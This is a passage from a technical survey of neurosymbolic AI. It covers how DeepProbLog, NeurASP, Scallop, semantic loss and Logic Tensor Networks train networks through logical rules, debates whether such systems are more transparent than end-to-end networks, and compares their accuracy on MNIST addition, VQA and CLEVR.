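Image A cannot be both a 3 and an 8, so these two proofs never hold in the same world. Their probabilities can therefore be added, unlike in the alarm example, and the sum 8 has probability 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. The other possible sums are 3 (from 3 + 0, with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28) and 13 (from 8 + 5, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18). The program returns 8 because it is the most probable sum.

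### Learning digits from sums

Now suppose the two images are a training example labelled only with the sum of their digits, 8. Training maximises the probability P of the correct sum by minimising the loss −ln P. Here P is 0.54, so the loss is about 0.62. It would be zero if P were 1.

Let a₃ and a₈ be the probabilities that A is a 3 or an 8, and let b₅ and b₀ be the probabilities that B is a 5 or a 0. The gradient for A follows directly from the formula for P:

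```
P = a₃·b₅ + a₈·b₀ = 0.54

∂P/∂a₃ = b₅ = 0.6
∂P/∂a₈ = b₀ = 0.4
```

Reading A as a 3 helps only if B is a 5, which has probability 0.6, while reading A as an 8 helps only if B is a 0, which has probability 0.4. Both gradients are positive, but the network cannot raise both probabilities, since its outputs must add up to one. Its last layer is a softmax, which turns a score sᵢ for each digit i into the probability e^sᵢ / Σⱼ e^sⱼ. The chain rule then gives the effect of each score on P:

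```
∂P/∂sᵢ = aᵢ · ( ∂P/∂aᵢ − Σⱼ aⱼ · ∂P/∂aⱼ )

score for "3":   0.7 × (0.6 − 0.54) = +0.042
score for "8":   0.3 × (0.4 − 0.54) = −0.042
```

Training therefore raises the score for "3" and lowers the score for "8". Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient from these scores back to the network's weights. Image B contributes its own gradient to the same weights, because one network classifies both images.

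Given that the sum is 8, the probability that A is a 3 is 0.42 / 0.54, or about 0.78. The update is the same as if someone had labelled image A "3 with probability 0.78, 8 with probability 0.22". The addition rule has turned a label for the sum into an uncertain label for each digit.

Such a label can be misleading, since A might be an 8 and B a 0. Other examples have to correct the mistake. A pair of images with the sum 0 must show two zeros, and a pair with the sum 18 must show two nines. Once the network recognises zeros, the sum of any pair that contains a zero reveals the other digit. But this correction depends on the training examples and the rules, and in some tasks a network can learn wrong concepts that still fit every label.

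### Computing the gradients in the circuit

DeepProbLog does not need a separate procedure for these derivatives. It evaluates the same circuit as before, but with a pair of values at each point instead of a single number. The pair consists of a probability and its gradient, which is a list with one entry for each probability that training can change. The addition and multiplication rules for these pairs are:

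```
(p, u) ⊕ (q, v) = (p + q,  u + v)
(p, u) ⊗ (q, v) = (p·q,    q·u + p·v)
```

These are the sum and product rules of calculus. Together with the values (0, 0) and (1, 0), which play the roles of zero and one, they form what Manhaeve and colleagues call the gradient semiring. (A semiring is a number system with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction.) For the two probabilities of image A, the calculation looks like this:

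```
A is 3 and B is 5:   (0.7, [1,0]) ⊗ (0.6, [0,0]) = (0.42, [0.6, 0])
A is 8 and B is 0:   (0.3, [0,1]) ⊗ (0.4, [0,0]) = (0.12, [0, 0.4])
the sum is 8:        the two results added (⊕)   = (0.54, [0.6, 0.4])
```

The result contains the query's probability and both gradients. If a fact has the pair (p, u), the circuit uses (1 − p, −u) for its negation.

The same method can train ordinary ProbLog probabilities, with or without a neural network. In the alarm program, the gradient of `calls(mary)` is 0.45 for the earthquake and 0.4 for the burglary. Manhaeve and colleagues also describe a game in which a player flips two coins, draws a ball from an urn, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin lands heads. From pictures of the coins and a record of wins and losses, the program has to learn what heads looks like and how many balls are red. If the network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability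 of heads and the second 0.2, the gradients for a win are 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second. The second coin matters only if the first landed tails and the ball is not red, so the network learns little about it from this example.

In one experiment on this joint learning, Manhaeve and colleagues replaced some of the sum labels in MNIST addition with random numbers. They also added a rule that allowed a label to be random, with a probability that the program had to learn. The learned probability was 21.2 percent when 20 percent of the labels were random, and 61.8 percent when 60 percent were.

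### Other systems in which rules infer the answer

Many other systems combine neural networks with written rules, and they differ mainly in where the rules act. NeurASP and Scallop are the closest to DeepProbLog because their rules also derive the answer from the network's outputs.

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) uses answer set programming, a logic language in which a solver searches for sets of facts that fit all the rules. These sets, called stable models, serve as the possible worlds. The program for MNIST addition has 100 stable models, one for each pair of digits. The solver lists the models that fit the label, so NeurASP does not need to compile a circuit. If the rules allow several models for the same network outputs, NeurASP splits the probability equally among them.

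The language makes it easy to write rules with exceptions. For example, a NeurASP program can treat cars as larger than people by default but infer that a particular car is a toy because it is smaller than the person next to it. The rules can also correct the network's mistakes. Yang and colleagues trained a network on only 15 pictures of Sudoku boards, and it identified every cell correctly on 15 percent of the test boards. When the program also required the digits to obey the rules of Sudoku and the puzzle to have a solution, the figure rose to 71 percent.

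Li, Huang and Naik (2023), in *Scallop*, use rules in Datalog, a relative of Prolog that comes from database research. Scallop attaches a tag to each fact and lets the programmer choose how to combine the tags, which makes it possible to trade exactness for speed. For Mary's call, some of the options would give:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) | 0.14 |
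| Minimum for "and", maximum for "or" | min(0.5, max(0.1, 0.2)) | 0.20 |
| Multiply for "and", add for "or" | 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) | 0.15 |
| Keep only the most probable proof | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |

More generally, Scallop can keep the k most probable proofs and calculate their combined probability without counting any world twice. Mary's call has only two proofs, so k = 2 gives the exact answer. Li and colleagues found that this method often worked best, usually with k = 3.

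The choice also affects what the network learns. With k = 1, the program in the addition example would keep the proof 3 + 5 and drop 8 + 0. The gradient for "8" would then be zero instead of 0.4, and training would push the network more strongly towards its current top prediction.

### Rules as a penalty during training

Instead of deriving answers from rules, a programmer can penalise a network for breaking them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, do this with the semantic loss. It treats the network's outputs pᵢ as the probabilities of independent yes-or-no variables and measures how likely they are to satisfy a constraint α:

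```
semantic loss = −log  Σ over all x that satisfy α  of   Π_{i true in x} pᵢ · Π_{i false in x} (1 − pᵢ)

total loss = ordinary loss + w · semantic loss
```

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light being on and 0.2 to a green light being on, and the constraint is that exactly one of them is on. The probability of satisfying the constraint is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.74, or about 0.30. The loss would be zero if the network were certain that only the red light was on, or certain that only the green light was on. Minimizing the loss pushes the network toward an answer that satisfies the constraint without indicating which answer is correct, so the loss also works on unlabeled images.

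For addition, Marconato and colleagues describe a version in which the network predicts the digits and, separately, the sum. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predicted digits add up to the correct label. In the example, this is −ln 0.54, the same loss that DeepProbLog uses. The two methods differ after training, when the semantic loss is no longer used and the sum comes straight from the network. The network could then output the digits 3 and 5 together with the sum 9.

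### Fuzzy truth values

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. The usual logical operations become arithmetic:

```
not a       = 1 − a
a and b     = a·b
a or b      = a + b − a·b
a implies b = 1 − a + a·b
```

"For all" becomes an average that gives extra weight to the lowest truth values, and "there exists" becomes one that gives extra weight to the highest. With one common setting, a rule that is fully true of two objects and true to degree 0.4 of a third has an overall truth of 1 − √(0.6² / 3), or about 0.65. A strict "for all" would use the minimum, 0.4. With the average, a rule can still be mostly true despite a few exceptions, which Badreddine and colleagues want because real data are noisy. Training adjusts the networks to make the rules as true as possible.

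These formulas resemble probability calculations, but they don't account for how statements relate to each other. If a programmer writes the sum 8 as "A is 3 and B is 5, or A is 8 and B is 0", its degree of truth is 0.42 + 0.12 − 0.42 × 0.12, or about 0.49. The probability is 0.42 + 0.12, or 0.54, because the two alternatives can't both be true. Rewording a rule can also change its value, even when the meaning stays the same. If "the light is red" has the value 0.6, then "the light is red and the light is red" has the value 0.36. Probabilistic logic gives 0.6 for both.

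### Rules that produce labels

Abductive learning uses rules to work backwards from the correct answer to the concepts. In the procedure that *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes, the network first predicts the concepts, and a logic program checks whether they lead to the correct answer. If they don't, the program finds all the combinations of concepts that would and selects the one that best fits the network's prediction. The network then trains on this combination, called a pseudo-label, as if it were true.

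Suppose the same two images have the label 13. The network's most probable digits are 3 and 5, which add up to 8. Six pairs of digits add up to 13, from 4 + 9 to 9 + 4. The pair 8 + 5 fits best because it changes only one digit, and the network already gave 8 some probability for image A. The network therefore trains on image A as an 8 and on image B as a 5.

This procedure doesn't require a gradient through the rules, so it works with any logic program that can find the combinations. But it uses only one combination at a time, whereas DeepProbLog divides its training signal among all of them. If the selected combination is wrong, the network learns false labels.

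Dividing the signal does not fully remove this danger. In the example with the sum 8, DeepProbLog's update made the leading explanation, 3 + 5, even more probable, and further updates on the same example would keep raising its probability. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) studies which of several possible explanations training settles on, and cites an earlier proof of "winner-take-all" behaviour in a simple classifier trained on sets of acceptable labels.

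### Which systems guarantee that answers obey the rules?

An answer must obey the rules if the rules derive it, but not if they only influence training. According to Marconato and colleagues, this gives the following picture:

| System | Rules during training | Rules when answering | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, NeurASP, Scallop | compute the probability of the label | derive the answer | yes |
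| Abductive learning | produce pseudo-labels | derive the answer | yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks | measure how true the predictions make the rules | select the label that fits best | not always |
| Semantic loss | penalise violations | none | no |

A Logic Tensor Network first picks the most probable concepts and then the label that best satisfies the rules. If the concepts break a rule, for instance because a traffic light is both red and green, no choice of label can fix the violation. NeurASP's guarantee holds only if its rules are still applied after training, which is optional.

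The guarantee matters less the better a network learns to follow the rules without it. Yang and colleagues trained a network to mark the shortest path between two points on a small grid with some connections removed, and used the rules only during training. Without any rules, 28.3 percent of its outputs formed a simple path, meaning an unbroken line without branches. Adding a rule that required such a path raised this to 96.6 percent, and further rules, such as one requiring the path to be as short as possible, raised it to 100 percent. But when the researchers also prohibited the removed connections, the share fell to 30.1 percent. They suggest that this rule was hard to learn because different connections were missing in each example. A penalty can therefore work very well or fail badly, and success on one set of inputs doesn't guarantee success on others.

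Even a full guarantee covers only the step from the concepts to the answer. If a driving program has a rule that the car must stop for pedestrians, but the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the program can output "proceed" and still satisfy the rule.

The most probable value of each concept does not always explain the program's answer. Suppose that a network gives each of two images a probability of 0.4 of being a 1, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 3. DeepProbLog would answer that the sum is 4, although the most probable digit in each image is 1. The sum 4 has three proofs (1 + 3, 3 + 1 and 2 + 2) with a total probability of 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.33, while the sum 2 has a probability of only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The program has followed its rule in every possible world, but a user has to look at the proofs of 4 to see why it gave that answer.

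## Why are these systems said to be more transparent than end-to-end networks?

A user who doubts an end-to-end network's answer has no proof or layout to check, although some of these networks produce attention maps. Manhaeve and colleagues complain that deep networks offer no justifications and that subject experts can't understand or modify the networks. Systems with rules are supposed to be more transparent because, according to Marconato and colleagues, people can trace every decision to interpretable concepts.

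*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings of "transparent". The one that fits best here is decomposability, which means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In a medical decision tree, for example, one node might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Module networks and logic programs are meant to be decomposable at a coarser level, where a person can explain each module or rule but not each weight inside a neural network.

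The argument that they achieve this needs four premises:

1. A person can read the program, and that program is what runs.
2. Its intermediate values mean what their names say.
3. The answer depends on the input only through those values.
4. The operations that combine the values are known exactly.

Suppose a driving system displays "red light, therefore stop". If the system is running a different program from the one displayed, the display is irrelevant. If the value called "red light" actually responds to pedestrians, the displayed reason is false. If the image can also influence the decision by another route, the car may have stopped for something the display leaves out. And if nobody knows how the system combines its values, the red light may have made no difference.

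### Do the two families satisfy the premises?

Systems in both families largely run the rules or layouts they display. ProbLog compiles its rules into a circuit that computes the probability the rules define, and a neural module network's layout determines which modules it contains and how they connect. Stack-NMN is a partial exception because it runs every module at every step, while Hu and colleagues display only the one with the highest weight. When they forced the model to use only that module, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, so the display is close to what the model runs. A network trained with the semantic loss is a clearer exception because it does not use the rules when it answers.

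Neither design ensures that the intermediate values represent what they are named for. Manhaeve and colleagues call the output of their digit classifier a latent representation because they train it only on sums. Marconato and colleagues point out that people tend to assume the names are accurate because in ordinary logic programming they are. Someone who writes a program for addition might define ten predicates for the left digit and ten for the right. A network that receives both images could use the left-digit predicates for the right digit and vice versa, and every sum would still be correct.

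DeepProbLog guarantees that the image affects the answer only through the named values, because the rules receive only the network's output probabilities. Module networks usually don't guarantee this. In Stack-NMN, the modules Transform, Answer and Compare all use the image features again. Answer adds up the image features, weighted by the attention map, and combines the result with information from the question. Unless the map covers the whole image, it limits which regions the module uses, but it doesn't limit what information the module takes from them.

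The 2015 layout for "Is there a red shape above a circle?" comes closer to being transparent, because after the two attend modules have processed the image, the remaining modules receive only attention maps. But the LSTM that reads the question also contributes to the answer, and no attention map shows its contribution.

The operations in a DeepProbLog program are known exactly, because a programmer wrote the rules and the circuit only adds and multiplies. Training can change which digits go into the addition rule, but not how the rule adds them. Most operations in a module network are learned. Andreas and colleagues note that nothing forces their "and" module to compute the overlap of two maps instead of their union. Stack-NMN uses fixed rules here, so its And module takes the smaller of the two maps' values in each cell and its Or module takes the larger. Its modules for finding objects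 and moving attention are still learned.

A DeepProbLog-style logic program therefore leaves one premise open, and a typical module network leaves three. This is why a readable layout can mislead even when the system runs it. Hu and colleagues suspect that a model trained on expert layouts may produce an intuitive layout that "may not actually be how it is solving the problem". The modules would run in the displayed order but do something other than what their names suggest.

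### What can a user do when the premises hold?

A user can trace an error to a step, correct it and run the program again. In the earlier addition example, the program answered 8 because the network read image A as a 3 (probability 0.7) rather than an 8 (0.3), and image B as a 5 (0.6) rather than a 0 (0.4). Suppose the correct sum is 13. A user who compares the predicted digits with the images can see that A is an 8. Setting the probability that A is an 8 to 1 and rerunning the program gives the correct answer, 13, a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. If the network had read both digits correctly and the sum had still been wrong, the error would have been in the rule.

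A user could also redraw a faulty circle map in a module network. However, the later modules learned from maps that other modules produced, so they may respond differently to a hand-drawn one. They may also get information about the circle directly from the image, in which case the correction could have little effect.

Rules are easy to change without retraining the network. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a network gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The car must stop for either, so the probability that it must stop is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. They then consider an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If it must still stop for pedestrians, the same network outputs give a probability of only 0.2 that it must stop in an emergency. But if the network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the car could drive into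 them under the edited rule.

Manhaeve and colleagues extend addition from single digits to longer numbers without further training. Users can also edit module networks by writing a new layout by hand. Andreas and colleagues suggest searching an image database with queries such as `IS(cat) AND NOT(IS(dog))`, which they call "visual SQL" after the standard database query language.

Rules also let us verify a property for all cases at once. Marconato and colleagues give the example of checking whether a car always stops when a pedestrian is on the road. With three yes-or-no concepts (pedestrian, red light and green light), only four combinations include a pedestrian, and the rules require the car to stop in all four. This proves that the rules are safe in this respect, but the car may still fail to stop if the network misses a pedestrian.

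Finally, a person affected by a decision can contest it. Discussing the European Union's proposed right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, Lipton argues that a useful explanation must give clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims and offer a way to change the decision if those claims are false. "The car stopped because the light was red" makes such a claim. Anyone with the image can check whether the light was red, and if it wasn't, the program can run again with the correct value.

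### How does one extract an explanation from a ProbLog program?

Vidal (2022), in *Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, objects to the obvious way of explaining an answer, which is to give the most probable possible world in which it is true, known as the most probable explanation. A world is only a list of facts, many of them irrelevant, and does not show how the answer follows from them. It can even point to the wrong reason. In Vidal's example, a player wins a game if red and green are both true, or if blue and yellow are. The four facts are independent, with probabilities of 0.4 for red, 0.9 for green, 0.5 for blue and 0.6 for yellow.

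The most probable proof of a win uses red and green and has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The proof from blue and yellow has a probability of only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Yet in the most probable world with a win, green, blue and yellow are true and red is false, so the player wins because of blue and yellow. That world has a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.162. The 0.36 for red and green is spread over four worlds, none of which has a probability above 0.108.

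Kimmig and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal set of probabilistic facts from which the answer follows, such as {red, green}. Such a set leaves out irrelevant facts, but it still leaves out the reasoning too. Vidal wants an explanation to include the reasoning, omit everything irrelevant, and be easy for non-experts to follow. A full tree of all the proofs would meet the first two requirements but is often too large for non-experts to follow easily.

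Vidal's solution is to turn each proof into a small program of its own. Take a program in which stressed people smoke, and so do people under the influence of a smoker:

```
0.8::stress(X) :- person(X).      person(ann).    person(bob).
0.3::influences(bob,carl).        0.1::influences(ann,bob).
smokes(X) :- stress(X).
smokes(X) :- influences(Y,X), smokes(Y).
```

To explain why Carl smokes, the method starts from the query and repeatedly replaces a condition with the conditions of a rule that proves it. If several rules would work, it builds a separate explanation for each. The user chooses which intermediate conclusions should stay visible. If `smokes` is visible, the most probable explanation is:

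```
query(smokes(carl)) :- influences(bob,carl), smokes1(bob).
smokes1(bob) :- stress(bob).
0.3::influences(bob,carl).
0.8::stress(bob).
```

(The name `smokes1` ties this step to one particular proof.) In words, Carl smokes because Bob influences him and Bob smokes, and Bob smokes because he is stressed. The probability of this proof is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. In the only other proof, Ann is stressed and influences Bob, who influences Carl. Its probability is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.024. Vidal proves that each explanation keeps the probability of its proof, and that all the explanations together give the query its original probability. Here the query's probability is 0.2448, slightly less than the sum because both proofs can hold at once.

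Vidal (2024), in *Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, extends the approach to rules that contain "not", which are harder to explain because a condition can fail in many ways. In one example, a person catches covid from an infected contact only if not protected, and a mask or a vaccination can give protection. Vidal combines the ways of being unprotected into one logical expression, where a simple method would produce twelve nearly identical proofs. The program can display this expression in ordinary language: the person was not protected because they wore no FFP2 mask and either were unvaccinated or were vulnerable and not young. The whole proof has a probability of about 0.15, while the other proof, which relies on the person's own positive test, has 0.9, so a user would see that one first.

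The same methods should work for DeepProbLog, since its programs become ordinary ProbLog programs once the network's outputs are filled in. The most probable proof that the digits in two images add up to 8 might read "A is a 3, with probability 0.7, and B is a 5, with probability 0.6". The proof does not show why the network classified A as a 3.

### What are the objections?

Drew McDermott raised the problem of names decades before either family existed. His *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) criticizes weak habits in AI research, including giving parts of programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he argues that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent". He suggests calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands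 something. Another of his examples, quoted in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, is a program that records happiness as a state of mind. The program looks much less impressive when "STATE-OF-MIND" is renamed "G1073".

The test gives different results for different logic programs:

```
addition(A, B, Sum) :- g1(A, X), g1(B, Y), Sum is X + Y.

stop :- g2.
stop :- g3.
```

The addition rule still constrains `g1` considerably, since `g1` must assign numbers to images that add up correctly for every pair in the training data. The driving rules place almost no restriction on `g2` and `g3`. Swapping the two leaves the program unchanged, so nothing in it determines which represents the pedestrian and which the red light. Most of the second program's meaning comes from the names, and training on the decision to stop cannot determine what `g2` and `g3` represent.

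Andreas and colleagues concede much of this when they call their module names "a notational convenience", and they rely on training to give the modules their meaning. They report that the colour detectors and attention-moving modules behaved as expected on SHAPES, but they support this with example maps rather than a measurement. Meeting McDermott's demand for proof on any new task still requires someone to check what the modules do.

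Another objection is that each part is still an opaque network. Neither family meets Lipton's full definition of decomposability, which includes every parameter. The best reply is that a small network with one named job is easier to test than a large network without one. An engineer can run a digit classifier on labelled digits and count its mistakes, but a network that maps two images directly to a sum has no part that can be tested this way. How much this helps depends on whether the hard part of the task is in the rules or in the network. If a tax program reads typed numbers and applies hundreds of rules, an engineer could inspect almost everything that could go wrong. In the driving program, the rules are trivial and the network does the hard part, which is spotting the pedestrian.

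Size can also make a system less transparent. Lipton points out that a long list of rules may be harder to understand than a compact neural network, since a person cannot keep the whole list in mind. Reading only one proof of an answer avoids much of this problem, because a proof uses only a few of the rules. But the answer's probability comes from all its proofs. When a program adds two-digit numbers shown in two images, for example, the answer 99 has 100 proofs, one for each pair from 00 + 99 to 99 + 00. The most probable proof is a good explanation when the network is confident, because it then accounts for nearly all of the answer's probability, but it may account for only a small part when the network is unsure.

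## How do they compare with end-to-end networks in accuracy and running cost?

The first module networks were more accurate than end-to-end networks on questions that took several steps. Andreas and colleagues compared theirs on SHAPES with an end-to-end network that joined an image network to an LSTM. The module network answered 90.6 percent of the questions correctly, and the end-to-end network 65.3 percent. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 63.0 percent, so the end-to-end network had learned very little. On questions whose layouts had six modules, the module network scored 85.2 percent, while the end-to-end network scored 61.7 percent, no better than this guess.

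However, SHAPES comes with a correct parse of every question, and Hu and colleagues point out that the module network needed these parses even during testing. Their own module network, N2NMN, used them only in training and reached 100 percent accuracy. It still reached 96.2 percent when they trained it without the parses.

### Accuracy on photographs

The results on photographs from the VQA dataset were less favorable to the modules. This table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type of question. The first two rows are baselines from earlier work.

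| System | Yes or no | Number | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| LSTM, question and image | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| Modules only | 69.4 | 30.7 | 22.7 | 42.7 |
| Modules and question-LSTM | 77.7 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 54.8 |

The full system scored slightly higher than the end-to-end baseline. But the modules alone, which received the photograph as input, scored lower than an LSTM that didn't receive it. Adding the question-LSTM to the modules raised the score by 12.1 points.

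The size of this bypass seems to depend on the type of question. On yes-or-no questions, the full system scored slightly lower than the question-only LSTM, so there is no sign that the displayed steps made it more accurate. Andreas and colleagues attribute the lower score to overfitting, where the modules fit the training examples too closely. On the "other" questions, such as those about objects and colours, the full system scored 12.7 points higher than the question-only LSTM. Most of that gain presumably came from the modules, since the LSTM does not receive the image.

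The 12.1 points do not measure how often the LSTM determined the answer. Some of them may reflect only grammar, such as the choice between "kite" and "kites", which the modules cannot make alone. The LSTM may also have determined many answers that the modules would have got right without it. Measuring the bypass directly would require comparing the modules' highest-scoring answer with the final answer on each question.

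Later module networks caught up with the best end-to-end networks of their time. N2NMN scored 64.9 percent on VQA, against 64.7 percent for the end-to-end network that had won the dataset's 2016 challenge. It caught up partly because of a better image network, which raised its score from 61.9 to 64.2 percent, while the search for better layouts added only 0.7 points. On VQA v2, a revised version of the dataset, Stack-NMN scored 64.1 percent without expert layouts and 64.0 percent with them. Hu and colleagues say that these datasets test visual recognition more than compositional reasoning, which would explain why the layouts mattered so little.

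End-to-end models are now clearly more accurate on questions about photographs. Huynh and colleagues credit much of the progress to models pretrained on large collections of images and text and then adapted to question answering. According to *Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2025), such models reach up to 80.0 percent on VQA v2 after training on the dataset. BLIP-2, which connects an image network to a language model, scored 65.0 percent without training on VQA v2, about the same as the module networks that had. These models had far more data than the module networks, so their lead does not show that modules reduce accuracy. According to the survey, high scores on this dataset also partly reflect guessing from the wording of the question.

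### CLEVR with and without expert layouts

CLEVR's questions require longer chains of steps, so the layout matters more. Hu and colleagues compared four module networks with MAC, an end-to-end network that repeats the same kind of step 12 times, attending to different words and image regions each time. PG+EE is the program generator and execution engine of Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues. TbD ("Transparency by Design") is a similar system whose modules are designed to produce readable attention maps.

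| System | Accuracy with expert layouts (%) | Accuracy without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| N2NMN | 83.7 | 69.0 |
| Stack-NMN | 96.5 | 93.0 |
| PG+EE | 96.9 | training does not converge |
| TbD | 99.1 | not supported |
| MAC (not modular) | not applicable | 98.9 |

Without expert layouts, N2NMN was hardly more accurate than an earlier end-to-end network with attention, which scored 68.5 percent. It did especially badly on questions that ask whether two objects have the same size, colour, material or shape, scoring between 48.6 and 53.9 percent, about the same as guessing yes or no. With expert layouts and a further search for better ones, its scores on these questions rose to between 82.8 and 92.6 percent.

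Stack-NMN removed most of this dependence on expert layouts, but when neither model was trained with them, it still answered 7.0 percent of questions wrong, compared with 1.1 percent for MAC. Hu and colleagues think this gap suggests a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They found that a second task could replace some of the missing supervision. When they also trained Stack-NMN to locate objects from descriptions, its accuracy on questions rose from 93.0 to 93.9 percent.

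TbD's result suggests a different trade-off, between accuracy and annotation. TbD is modular and slightly more accurate than MAC, but it cannot learn without expert layouts. TbD and PG+EE also need more detailed layouts than Stack-NMN because they use separate modules to find shapes and colours, while Stack-NMN uses one module for both.

*Reasoning in Computer Vision* reports that NS-VQA, which runs ordinary code on a table of detected objects, scored 99.8 percent on CLEVR. It concludes that explicit programs are worthwhile when the images are clean and the set of possible programs is well defined. But this accuracy also depends on having at least 270 correct programs and 4,000 fully labelled scenes as annotations.

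Several systems score above 98 percent on the standard CLEVR test, so it can no longer separate the best ones. A near-perfect score also doesn't show how well a system handles new combinations, since *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* reports that many systems with such scores do much worse on CoGenT.

### What the rules are worth in MNIST addition

In their first experiment with DeepProbLog, Manhaeve and colleagues compared it with a convolutional network, a standard type of image-recognition network, that received both digit images and chose one of the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate. Its advantage is largest when there are few training examples:

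| Task | Training examples | DeepProbLog (%) | Convolutional network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two one-digit numbers | 30,000 | 97.2 | 93.5 |
| | 3,000 | 92.2 | 78.3 |
| | 300 | 67.2 | 23.6 |
| Two two-digit numbers | 15,000 | 95.2 | 60.9 |
| | 1,500 | 87.2 | 1.3 |
| | 150 | 72.7 | 0.8 |

DeepProbLog has to recognise only ten digits, while the convolutional network has to learn the sum for each of 100 pairs of digits. With two-digit numbers there are 10,000 pairs and 199 possible sums, so 150 training examples cannot include every sum. However, DeepProbLog's results with 300 examples varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

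The addition rule also makes DeepProbLog less sensitive to wrong training labels. When random numbers replaced 60 percent of the training labels, DeepProbLog still scored 92.9 percent on correctly labelled test examples, while the convolutional network scored 52.7 percent. With 80 percent random labels, DeepProbLog fell to 46.4 percent, but a version with an extra rule for random labels scored 73.2 percent.

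These comparisons mostly measure the benefit of being given the rule for addition. A programmer wrote that rule into DeepProbLog, while the convolutional network had to infer it from examples. The gap also depends on the baseline. Manhaeve and colleagues tried a second network that processes each image separately with the same weights, so it does not have to learn anew what a 3 looks like in each position. It learned faster and was more accurate than the first baseline, but was still less accurate than DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog is useful when the rule is known but the individual digits are not labeled. With those labels, one could train an ordinary classifier and add its outputs with one line of code.

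Even a correct rule may not provide enough supervision. In one DeepProbLog experiment, two networks were trained to recognise heads and tails from pictures of two coins, labelled only with whether the coins showed the same side. Training found no solution in 56 of 100 runs. Adding ten examples that were also labelled with the side of one coin reduced the failure rate to 7 percent.

### Comparisons with multimodal models

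Multimodal models, trained on huge collections of text and images, can attempt these tasks without training on the datasets. Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, compared three of them with LEFT and NeSyCoCo, two systems that run logical programs over concepts learned from CLEVR. Their tests also included CLEVR-Humans, which has human-written questions about similar scenes.

| System | CLEVR (%) | CLEVR-Humans (%) |
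|---|---|---|
| NeSyCoCo | 99.7 | 56.1 |
| LEFT | 99.5 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2VL-7B | 93.6 | 84.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.3 | 86.0 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 85.0 | 80.0 |

On CLEVR's own questions, the trained logical systems beat the multimodal models, especially in counting, where NeSyCoCo scored 99.8 percent and InternVL2.5 scored 74.6 percent. On the questions that people wrote, the multimodal models led by more than 20 points.

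The logical systems failed partly because the language was freer. Both use a language model to translate the question into a strict logical notation, and about a third of the resulting programs did not run. The systems had also learned only a limited set of concepts. When Kamali and Kordjamshidi replaced the concepts learned from CLEVR with the outputs of a multimodal model, accuracy on CLEVR-Humans rose from 56.1 to 68.5 percent. Their own system, in which a language model writes Python programs, reached 87.7 percent, slightly more than the best multimodal model alone.

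In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) asked whether it is still worth training a network to supply the concepts. They compared the better of Scallop and ISED, two systems that train a network through a program, with multimodal models that supplied concepts to a program without training for the task. The trained systems were 11 percentage points better at adding five handwritten digits, 25 points better at evaluating handwritten formulas and 31 points better at naming plants from their leaves. The multimodal models were 15 points better on CLEVR and 39 points better at working out family relationships from a text.

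Some of the trained systems' lead may not reflect better perception. Human evaluators looked at the leaves that Scallop classified correctly and the untrained model did not, and found that Scallop had the correct concepts for only 16 percent of them.

Both sides of that comparison used a written program, so it can't show whether the program itself helps. Stein and colleagues tested this separately with the multimodal model Gemini 2.0 Flash on CLEVR and the family relationships. The model either reasoned through the question in words or supplied concepts to a program. Accuracy stayed high with the program as the questions required more steps, but the model did worse without it.

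The multimodal models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and those in the table are small. Newer models may have closed the gaps in counting and in long chains of steps. End-to-end models' lead on photographs and freely worded questions is less likely to have shrunk, because these older models already had it.

A small trained network still has a lower running cost. The digit classifier in DeepProbLog has about 44,000 parameters (adjustable weights), while InternVL2.5-8B has about 8 billion, roughly 180,000 times as many. Stein and colleagues accept that small specialised models make sense where computing power is limited.

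### Why exact inference can become expensive

A module network takes a predictable amount of computation because its layout contains a limited number of modules. The main inconvenience is that different questions need different networks, while graphics processors (GPUs) are fastest when they perform the same operations on many examples at once. Andreas and colleagues therefore grouped questions whose layouts have the same structure, such as "What color is the cat?" and "Where is the truck?". Stack-NMN doesn't need this grouping, but it runs every module at every step.

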